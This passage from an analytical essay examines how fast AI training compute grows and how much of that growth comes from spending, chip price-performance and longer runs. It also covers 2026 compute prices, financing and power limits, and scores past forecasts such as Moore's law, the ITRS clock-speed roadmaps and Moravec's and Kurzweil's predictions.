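| Independent groups worked on the problem | They make similar progress at similar times | Three rivals developed magnetoresistive heads four years after IBM | Rivals copy each other, share suppliers and hire each other's staff |
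| A new technology replaced the first | The pace survives the change | DNA sequencing became far faster at getting cheaper, then slowed | People choose the successor and the measure afterwards |

The choice of cases can bias all of these tests. Kelly went looking for exponential trends, so the collection could not include technologies that people worked on just as hard but that never improved exponentially. Even the trends that later slowed, like disk density, are famous because they first held for decades. A fairer sample would start with every technology that looked promising at some past date and follow them all. When Thompson and Best assessed disks in 2000, the same issue of IBM's journal had papers on two possible successors, one storing data as holograms and the other as marks made by microscopic probes. Neither reached the mass market, so neither has a long price series to extrapolate.

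## Computing for AI: how much of the growth is bought

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, training compute doubles about every five months, while the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years. Most of the difference comes from companies spending more money to buy more chips and run them for longer.

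### Splitting the growth

The compute in a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = money spent on chips × speed per dollar × share of that speed achieved × length of the run

Their yearly growth factors therefore multiply too. If spending doubles and price-performance rises 50%, compute triples.

Epoch AI finds that leading runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Developers rarely disclose what share of their chips' peak speed they achieve, so this calculation assumes the share hasn't changed. Raising it can't add much in the long run anyway, because a developer who achieves 40% of peak speed can gain at most another factor of 2.5. With price-performance growing 49% a year, growth in spending on chips must have supplied the remaining factor of 5 ÷ (1.49 × 1.4), or about 2.4 a year.

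A similar calculation works for all the AI chips sold, whose combined computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, has been rising about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by 1.49 gives about 2.5.

| | Total growth per year | From spending | From price-performance | From longer runs |
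|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.49-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.49-fold | – |

Spending accounts for more than half of the doublings in both rows. The split is rough, since the training figures start in 2020 and the price-performance figure in 2023. Longer runs also cost money, because a company pays for each extra month it uses the chips. Together, more chips and longer runs would multiply the cost of a run by 2.4 × 1.4, or about 3.4, each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a figure close to this, 3.5-fold growth in training costs.

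If a developer wants training compute to grow fourfold every year without longer or more efficient runs, and price-performance improves 49% a year, spending has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $100 million today, the cost of a run would reach about $14 billion in five years and roughly $2 trillion in ten. Over those ten years, compute would grow about a million-fold, with a factor of 54 coming from better chips and about 19,500 from higher spending. With the budget fixed at $100 million, compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every six months. The growth of training compute therefore depends strongly on how much developers choose to spend.

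Run length will probably stop growing before the other factors do. A long run has to start early, with the chips and methods of that time, so a shorter run that starts later can overtake it. Suppose the amount a new run can accomplish per day grows at a continuous rate g. By a fixed finishing date, a run of length T will have accomplished an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. If new runs become 3.8 times as productive each year, for example, g is 1.33 and the best length is nine months. Epoch AI also puts the economic limit at about nine months, and expects leading runs to reach it around 2027. Fivefold growth would then drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. But the limit moves with the pace of everything else. If new runs became only twice as productive each year, the best length would be about 17 months.

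### OpenAI's 2018 estimate

People were already worrying about the cost of such growth in 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11-fold a year. Chips were improving far more slowly, so developers had to use many more of them, which they could afford while the largest runs were still cheap.

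Ryan Carey replied the same year, in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, that the runs would soon cost too much and the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University calculated that if the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by 2026.

The critics were right that budgets could not sustain OpenAI's rate. Epoch AI estimates that computing for AI has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas at OpenAI's rate it would have grown more than a million-fold. But fivefold growth a year is still very fast, and it lasted because companies raised their budgets far above what they had reached by 2018. We therefore can't predict how fast computing will grow just by showing that one growth rate is unaffordable.

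### Smaller runs than outsiders expected

Estimates for the newest models are less certain than the long trend suggests, because most leading companies keep their training figures secret and Epoch AI has little data on their models after early 2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that outside estimates had typically been too high. Extending Grok 4's figure at fivefold a year would give about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026, around 50 times Kaplan's figure.

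Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows for larger runs behind the top models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov added that Nvidia's Rubin performs 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. It is therefore hard to tell from a count of operations how many chips a run needed unless the developer also gives the precision.

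A run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with the computing Anthropic pays for. Epoch AI thinks the company probably had chips equivalent to more than a million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. A million H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would finish such a run in about three days. The rest of the time, Anthropic can use its chips to serve customers, run experiments and train other models. A company's spending on computing can therefore grow faster than its largest training run for years.

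### Better chips and higher rents in 2026

By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Chips were still improving, and an older chip's rent normally falls as better ones come out. At the higher price, a customer gets 23% less computing for the same money, which cancels about eight months of progress at the 49% rate. That rate is based on purchase prices through the end of 2025, so it doesn't reflect the rise in rents.

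One large deal appears to imply a much bigger increase. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and for Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Counting only the chips in Colossus 1, that is up to $5.70 per chip-hour. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest it had about a million H100-equivalents on average, which is a little under $2 per chip-hour.

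These figures are consistent with a 30% increase across the market. The $15 billion is a maximum and also pays for chips in Colossus 2. If Anthropic gets as many chips there as in Colossus 1, the price drops to about $2.85. Anthropic was buying a very large amount of capacity during a shortage, while OpenAI's average probably includes contracts signed before the shortage. The 30% figure is a better guide to general rents than the Colossus price, which is closer to what one buyer would pay to get many more chips quickly.

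Demand was probably the main cause. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argues that computing prices should also rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. A better model makes each chip-hour more valuable, so customers will pay more for it.

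Memory also became more expensive. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make in large amounts. Micron has said that this memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so when the three companies shift production lines to AI, they make much less memory for everyone else, and prices rise for both kinds. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, which means memory costs rose 57% relative to the cost of all other components. Some of that increase came from putting more memory on each chip, not from higher prices.

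A shortage also lets sellers keep more of the benefit of a better chip. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia, which gets most of the spending on AI chips, has relatively high margins. If Nvidia doubles a chip's speed and also doubles its price, buyers get no more computing per dollar, even though the technology has improved. Cloud companies can likewise raise the rents they charge for faster chips.

New data centres would relieve the shortage, but a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if electricity were the whole operating cost, doubling its price would add little compared with the cost of the chips and buildings. Owners can therefore easily afford higher power prices, but getting a grid connection is slow.

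None of these causes means that chip technology had stopped improving. Memory is a partial exception, because its speed has lagged behind that of arithmetic for years, but a shortage caused the sudden price increase. Price-performance is therefore a poor measure of technical progress over a year or two.

### Spending and power

Hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate of almost $1 trillion a year covers the whole industry, so the two figures are compatible. Some of the money pays for leases and power contracts for later years rather than chips. Epoch AI counted $156 billion of capital spending by the largest companies in the first quarter, up from $141 billion the quarter before.

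The capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing faster than the cash from their operations, and in June Epoch AI projected that it would exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors, so the growth of AI computing would depend more on what lenders and shareholders think of it.

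So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which benefits when Google's chips sell, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The largest protected part of the loan, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected part pays 8.5%. That difference on $24 billion is $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that, because part of the higher rate compensates the unprotected lenders for being repaid last.

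This is a small amount for Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026, but the evidence is one successful deal during a boom. The guarantors also profit from the boom, so a slump could weaken Anthropic and, at the same time, make its suppliers less willing to guarantee new loans.

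Power may slow the growth sooner. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. It expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth.

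The projection implies much slower growth in computing than in recent years. Three-quarters of the increase is about 43 gigawatts of continuous demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's power use in 2026 at tens of gigawatts worldwide. If that use averaged 20 gigawatts in 2025, adding 43 would roughly triple it by 2030. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, as leading ones have, total AI computing would grow about 17-fold in five years, or 76% a year. If AI's power use averaged 10 gigawatts in 2025 instead, the rate would be 95%. In 2025, total AI computing tripled, a 200% increase. Either AI will use more electricity than the IEA expects, or the growth of AI computing will slow well before 2030.

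### Better methods as a separate trend

Algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of growth in compute. Epoch AI measures this progress by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. After a tenfold improvement, for example, 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as good as one that used to take 10²⁶.

The cost of running AI models has fallen especially fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

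The 13-fold figure reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better methods.

The two studies cover different periods and benchmarks, and their averages also depend on how many recent achievements they include. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of answering the science questions fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall is probably the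 premium disappearing.

Prices can also fall because investors are covering losses, as Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Their claim that AI is getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology needs some caution too, because their series for computing ends in 2001 and they extrapolated the cost of AI before 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out. But the 13-fold drop is so much faster than the other trends that moderate errors wouldn't change the ranking.

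Although the same results have become cheaper to achieve, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and did more reasoning before answering. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per question.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the gain in training from better methods is about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. It forecasts about 20-fold catch-up progress over the next year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. That range is so wide that it is hard to tell whether better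 methods or more compute will contribute more.

### Whether better methods need more compute

Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress would continue if compute stopped growing, partly because some improvements help large models more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was huge and grew with scale.

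This can make growth in compute look like progress in methods. Suppose a new method's saving is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.2. If compute grows fivefold a year, the saving grows by 5^0.2, or 38% a year, without any new ideas. The saving stops growing when compute does, so a researcher who credited the 38% to better methods would expect too much progress after that point. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress, and moderate evidence that trying to limit such progress without limiting compute wouldn't work.

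Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a laboratory with little computing may not learn which ideas are worth using. Kaplan argues that better methods have contributed most of the recent gains in capability, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan's data, as summarized in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, show that a model can become much more capable without a better base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning made much of the difference, but it also takes compute, and reasoning models like o1 use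 more compute for each answer. The comparison therefore shows that gains can come from outside pretraining, but not that those gains need little compute.

Compute has grown throughout the boom while methods have improved, so we can't tell from the data how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. Sahal's equivalence involves the same problem, because cost and cumulative production change together. A long freeze in the supply of chips would help us find out, but there hasn't been one.

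### Growth after 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* claims that more compute is the key to better AI. If that is right and better AI brings in more revenue, companies can keep paying for larger data centres. Leading developers also have some room to grow their computing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most computing had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%.

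That room could run out around 2030. If the two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion by 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

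The case against fast growth after 2030 is therefore strong unless AI transforms the economy first. We can't tell from past trends in chips whether it will, because that depends on how much additional output AI produces and who gets the income.

If spending on AI chips stopped rising, growth in computing would slow gradually. Suppose annual spending had stayed at its 2025 level, after a year in which the total stock of computing tripled. With price-performance still improving 49% a year and no chips retired, the stock would have roughly doubled in 2026, then grown 74% in 2027 and 63% in 2028. Growth would keep falling towards 49% a year, and eventually lower if silicon approached its efficiency limits. At 49% a year, a tenfold gain takes about six years, compared with less than a year and a half at fivefold growth a year.

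### What lenders and laws can change

Each part of the growth depends on different decisions. The table gives some examples.

| Component | A financing decision | A regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Lenders refuse new loans, or suppliers stop guaranteeing them | Governments speed up or delay permits and grid connections |
| Price-performance | Large buyers pay to design their own chips and avoid Nvidia's margin | Export rules leave some buyers with worse chips |
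| Length of runs | Investors press for earlier releases | A required delay makes an older run less competitive |
| Better methods | Companies spend more on experiments or less | Developers must wait before using a new model for AI research |

The last kind of rule is already under discussion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. A single delay like this shifts the trend later without changing its slope. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by about 20% in six weeks.

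A delay repeated with every generation does slow the rate of growth. Anthropic wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. If a generation takes six months and better methods bring sixfold progress a year, adding 75 days to every generation would reduce this to about 3.5-fold. The effect would probably be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's own delay, which would be a problem for voluntary rules in general.

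Limits on compute become less effective as methods improve. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress.

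Limiting one factor also encourages companies to invest in the others. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan replied that a limit based on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which raises capability without changing the loss. GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before o3, a more capable model.

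## The record of long-range forecasts about computing

A hindcast tests a forecasting rule against past data, but nobody had to trust that rule at the time. Forecasts made in advance also depended on which trend people chose to extend and what they thought might stop it. A forecast needs a date, a defined quantity and a time horizon to be scored fairly, and many of the best-known forecasts about computing lack at least one of these.

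### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, Moore forecast that components would be cheapest to make in 1975 on chips that held 65,000 of them. The most complex chip he could cite in 1975 had about 32,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, or one every 13 months instead of every 12. That is a small error for a forecast extrapolated from five data points.

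The scoring does swap one quantity for another, though. Moore had forecast the number of components at which each one cost least, and the 1975 figure is for the most complex chip. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law*, defended the swap by arguing that costs rise so steeply past the cheapest point that the two numbers can't be far apart. That is plausible, but it leaves the original quantity unscored. The chip was also an unusual one, a charge-coupled memory that The Electrochemical Society describes as well outside the mainstream. The largest memory chip in general use had less than half of 65,000 transistors. (It also had a capacitor for every bit, and Moore counted components of all kinds, so its total was probably close to 32,000 as well.)

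The 1975 revision is the version people now quote, but it did worse over its first ten years. Moore expected the number of components per chip to keep doubling yearly for a while, slow to doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and reach several million within ten years. The slowdown came immediately. By 1980 the number had doubled two and a half times instead of five, so the forecast for that year was about 5.7 times too high.

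Moore later attributed the error in his forecast to "too much information". The calculation from chip size and line width implied an immediate slowdown, but Intel had a charge-coupled memory with four times the capacity almost ready to announce, and another four times larger in development. Moore therefore expected a few more years of growth at the old rate. Intel never sold those products, and the calculation alone would have given a better forecast than his inside knowledge did.

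According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law*, the number of transistors on the largest microprocessors doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. But in 1975 Moore did not forecast that this pace would last another 35 years. Even in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006), he saw no end to the trend but said he was looking only a decade or so ahead. People forecast the long trend in short stretches and could revise the forecast each time they renewed it.

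### The panel of 1964

Moore also recalled a panel of semiconductor executives in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore admired Haggerty's forecast. He thought Knowles's was ridiculous because Fairchild was then struggling to produce only a few gates.

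The three forecasts could not all be right. At 250,000 gates per wafer, 750 million gates a year would take only 3,000 wafers, and at $10 each the entire industry's wafers would have cost $30,000 a year to make. Moore reports that Knowles's number came true and that Haggerty's was far too low.

When Hogan made his forecast, a wafer was about an inch across, with an area of five square centimetres. His $10 per wafer is therefore about $2 per square centimetre, or $9 in 1992 money. The industry's 1992 roadmap put the processing cost at $4 per square centimetre. By this rough comparison, his forecast was off by a factor of about two after 28 years.

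This story is one participant's recollection from four decades later, and Moore gives a horizon only for Haggerty's forecast. It is still useful because it shows that the forecasts about manufacturing did well while Haggerty underestimated demand, presumably because cheap gates created uses that nobody in 1964 could have counted. Moore's 2003 talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, gives a similar example about cost. In about 1960, industrial engineers at Western Electric studied the time and materials needed to make a transistor and concluded that it might eventually cost about 60 cents to build. By 2003 the average transistor sold for two ten-millionths of a dollar, three million times less.

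### Forecasts that the trend would end

Kelly's essay in The Technium contains a much-repeated list of people who wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law. Some of the entries are weaker than they look. Kelly reports that IBM scientists gave the law ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988, but names no scientist or document. Kelly also writes that Moore expected the law to end at 250 nanometres. In the 2003 talk, Moore remembered thinking only that printing with light could go no finer than 1 micrometre, a couple of wavelengths of visible light, and later that the limit might be 250 nanometres. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said the 1-micrometre limit was the conventional wisdom of the time. Both beliefs were about one manufacturing step, and neither included a date.

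The third case is Len Jelinek, an analyst at the market research firm iSuppli, whom Kelly misidentifies as a director at a major semiconductor manufacturer. According to Evertiq's *Is Moore’s Law becoming academic?* (2009), Jelinek actually claimed that below 18 to 20 nanometres, manufacturing tools would cost more than volume production could ever repay, though further shrinking would still be possible in the laboratory. iSuppli expected the industry to reach that point in 2014.

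In the same year, Moore guessed that silicon had "maybe five" good years left, according to Silicon UK's *Prediction Accurate, 44 Years Later*. IRDS (2016), the successor to the industry's shared roadmap, contains a later and more technical forecast about ground rules, the smallest dimensions a designer may use.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM scientists: ten years left | 1978 | 1988 | Wrong |
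| IBM scientists: ten years left | 1988 | 1998 | Wrong |
| Moore: conventional optics will not print finer than 0.18 micrometres | 1995 | No date | Wrong: chip makers used lenses and ultraviolet light for much finer features |
| Jelinek: finer processes will not pay in volume production | 2009 | 2014 | Wrong: Intel was selling 14-nanometre chips in 2014 |
| Moore: silicon has perhaps five good years left | 2009 | 2014 | Wrong |
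| IRDS: ground rules almost stop shrinking | 2016 | About 2024 | Close: imec plans to cut gate spacing only from 48 to 39 nanometres between 2026 and 2038 |

The forecast that came closest named a specific dimension. Moore made another fairly specific forecast in 2003 that also did well. He predicted that conventional transistors would last another ten years, plus or minus two, and suggested a design with the gate wrapped around three sides as a possible successor. Intel began selling chips with such transistors in 2012.

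The forecast that Moore's law will end, by contrast, is nearly impossible to score. Yearly doubling ended in about 1975, clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, and logic density is now on course to double only every seven years, yet the largest AI packages still have about as many transistors as doubling every two years implies. So both someone who predicted the end for 2005 and someone who denied it can claim to have been right. Mack bet a Lotus sports car on the future of extreme ultraviolet lithography, and according to IEEE Spectrum the bet was declared a draw.

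In 1996, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson defined the end of Moore's law as the point when the cost per bit begins to rise permanently. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore’s Law was greatly exaggerated*, he claims a record of 38 to 0 on Moore's law. But no one can tell in any given year whether a rise is permanent, so his definition makes it hard to prove an optimist wrong. An example of a testable claim is that the densest logic process in volume production will take more than four years to double its transistors per square millimetre, averaged over the next eight years.

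The long list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence for continued growth than it seems. If a trend lasts fifty years, every prediction that it would end sooner turns out to be wrong, however high the risk was along the way. A trend with a one-in-five chance of ending each decade would still have about a one-in-three chance of lasting five decades (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Mark Bohr of Intel joked that the end is always ten years away, as quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, which is a fair description of the forecasts but not an estimate of the risk.

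### Thirty gigahertz by 2010

The most instructive failures came from people who expected growth to continue. In April 2002, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast that processors would have 30 GHz clocks and 10 billion transistors by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). The largest chips of 2010 had about 3 billion transistors, so his transistor forecast was about three times the actual figure, and his clock forecast was about eight times the actual speed.

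Gelsinger's forecast of 30 GHz already allowed for slower growth. Clock speeds had been doubling roughly every 18 months, and Intel's fastest processor ran at 2.4 GHz. Another eight years at that pace would have given more than 90 GHz, whereas reaching 30 GHz required a doubling only every 2.2 years.

The industry's shared roadmap contained a similar error over a longer horizon. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the clock-speed table from the 2001 edition, which a working group chaired by Kahng helped to prepare. The table projected 4.0 GHz for 2004, 6.7 for 2007, 11.5 for 2010, 19.3 for 2013 and 28.8 for 2016. The first figure was close, since Intel released a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 in November 2004. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at between 4 and 5 GHz, so the last figure was about six times too high, which a check of the table after three years would not have revealed.

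About half of the past gains in clock speed had come from splitting the work into shorter steps, and Kahng explained that designers had nearly exhausted this method. The working group therefore stopped assuming that clock speeds would double with every generation, and projected that they would rise mainly in line with transistor speed. It did not allow enough for heat. Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, had already warned publicly about heat in 1999, with a chart that showed processors' power density climbing towards that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle.

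Later editions of the roadmap cut the forecast growth rate for clock speeds in stages. Kahng recounts in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the group lowered it from 17% a year to 8% in 2007, after accepting that a processor could use no more than about 130 watts. The group could already see speeds flattening, but it kept forecasting growth because it feared that a forecast of zero would stall innovation that other chips needed. By 2013 the likely figure was 4%. Top desktop speeds actually rose from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to 5.7 GHz in 2022, an average of 2.3% a year.

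That admission supports the view that the roadmaps set targets, but they were also meant as forecasts. ITRS (2001) describes earlier editions as offering both an outlook on major trends 15 years ahead and clear targets for researchers, so the usual defence that the roadmaps were never meant as predictions is only half right. Kahng acknowledges a tension between roadmapping and extrapolation. An optimistic target can be useful to a supplier, but a reader who takes it as an unbiased forecast will expect too much progress.

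In the same 2001 tables, the forecast half-pitch of memory chips (half the distance between neighbouring lines) was 22 nanometres for 2016. Samsung began producing its 18-nanometre-class memory that year. The committee was slightly too cautious about dimensions but wrong by a factor of six about speed. It made both forecasts at the same time and over the same horizon, so its general skill at forecasting can't explain the difference. Clock speeds could not keep rising after Dennard scaling failed, even though dimensions could keep shrinking.

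### Computing per $1,000

Moravec and Kurzweil made some of the few forecasts of computing power that give dates and look twenty years or more ahead. Both set their targets at their estimates of the human brain's computing power. Their hardware forecasts can be right even if those estimates are wrong or a machine with that much computing power would not be intelligent.

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Both forecasts came true early. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 with a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that cost about $5 million. In 2017, 13 years before Moravec's date for the personal computer, Nvidia released a $699 graphics card that could do about 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

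The second success depends on counting graphics cards, which are good at repetitive arithmetic but little else, whereas Moravec had a general-purpose computer in mind. An ordinary processor bought for the same money in 2017 did less than a tenth as much computation. Still, his forecast, made 29 years earlier, before graphics processors existed, was cautious by one reasonable measure and might still come true by the other.

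Kurzweil expected much faster growth. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and 20,000 trillion in 2019. The first forecast was right if graphics cards count, because a card that cost under $400 in 2009 could perform 2.7 trillion. The second was about 1,500 times too high, since a top consumer card in 2019 performed about 13 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

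In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil moved the date when $1,000 would buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second to about 2023. By then, $1,000 in 2001 money was worth about $1,700, enough to buy Nvidia's best consumer graphics card but not the rest of the computer. That card did 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 1/240 of the forecast. With 4-bit numbers it did about 1,300 trillion, or about 1/15. Kurzweil did not say how precise a "calculation" had to be, so the shortfall can only be narrowed to this range. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, that means a delay of 10 to 20 years.

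Both forecasters expected growth to continue, but Kurzweil also expected the growth rate to keep rising. Going from one trillion to 20,000 trillion in ten years requires a doubling about every eight months, faster than the one-year doubling time Kurzweil gave for the late 1990s. A forecast of steady exponential growth would have been far more accurate. In Nordhaus's series, growth did speed up in the mid-1980s, and Kurzweil treated that as part of a lasting pattern just before it reversed.

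### The Air Force curve and the 57-inch wafer

Kelly's story that the US Air Force's 1953 speed curve predicted orbital flight is second-hand. He takes it from Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, published more than forty years later, and cites no Air Force document.

Aircraft speeds alone are unlikely to have suggested such a forecast, since reaching orbit by 1957 required 28,000 kilometres an hour, 23 times the 1953 aircraft record. The forecast makes more sense if the Air Force also plotted rockets. An American two-stage rocket had reached about 8,300 kilometres an hour in 1949, and orbit required only 3.4 times that speed. But then the curve would not have been a revelation, because its last points would have been the rockets that led to Sputnik. Kelly, however, writes that none of the technology for such journeys existed in 1953.

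Aircraft speeds soon stopped following any such curve. A Lockheed SR-71 set a record of about 3,530 kilometres an hour in 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it since. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. The 1953 curve would have been a good guide for planning spacecraft, but the Air Force wanted it for planning aeroplanes, and using it for that would have wasted a great deal of money.

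Moore used a wafer to make fun of this kind of reasoning. In the 1975 speech, he said that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to continue, but he gave no figure. An Intel colleague later calculated from the original data that the trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. (Kelly gives the size as nearly two metres, but 57 inches is 1.45 metres.) Going from the three-inch wafers of 1975 to 57 inches would have required growth of 12.5% a year. By 2000, chip makers were starting to use 12-inch wafers, so the actual growth was 5.7% a year.

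Serious forecasts of wafer size did not do well either. *Looking to the Future* (2016), a review of the industry's roadmaps, shows that the first one allowed for wafers of up to 400 millimetres by 2007. According to Allan (2010), the roadmap later put production on 450-millimetre wafers in 2014–16. Chip makers were still using 300-millimetre wafers in 2016, and they still do. Larger wafers are physically possible, but Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2014 that tools which process a wafer area by area made up 80% of its cost, so a bigger wafer would save little.

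In 1995, Moore used an absurd extrapolation to argue that growth in chip sales had to slow. Sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and the trend implied 1% by 2005, 10% by 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. The argument required no theory of the chip market, because a share can't exceed 100%. Moore also doubted that the share would go much above 1%. In 2008, SPIE's *FAB Expectations* put sales at about $250 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world output.

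### What systematic scoring has found

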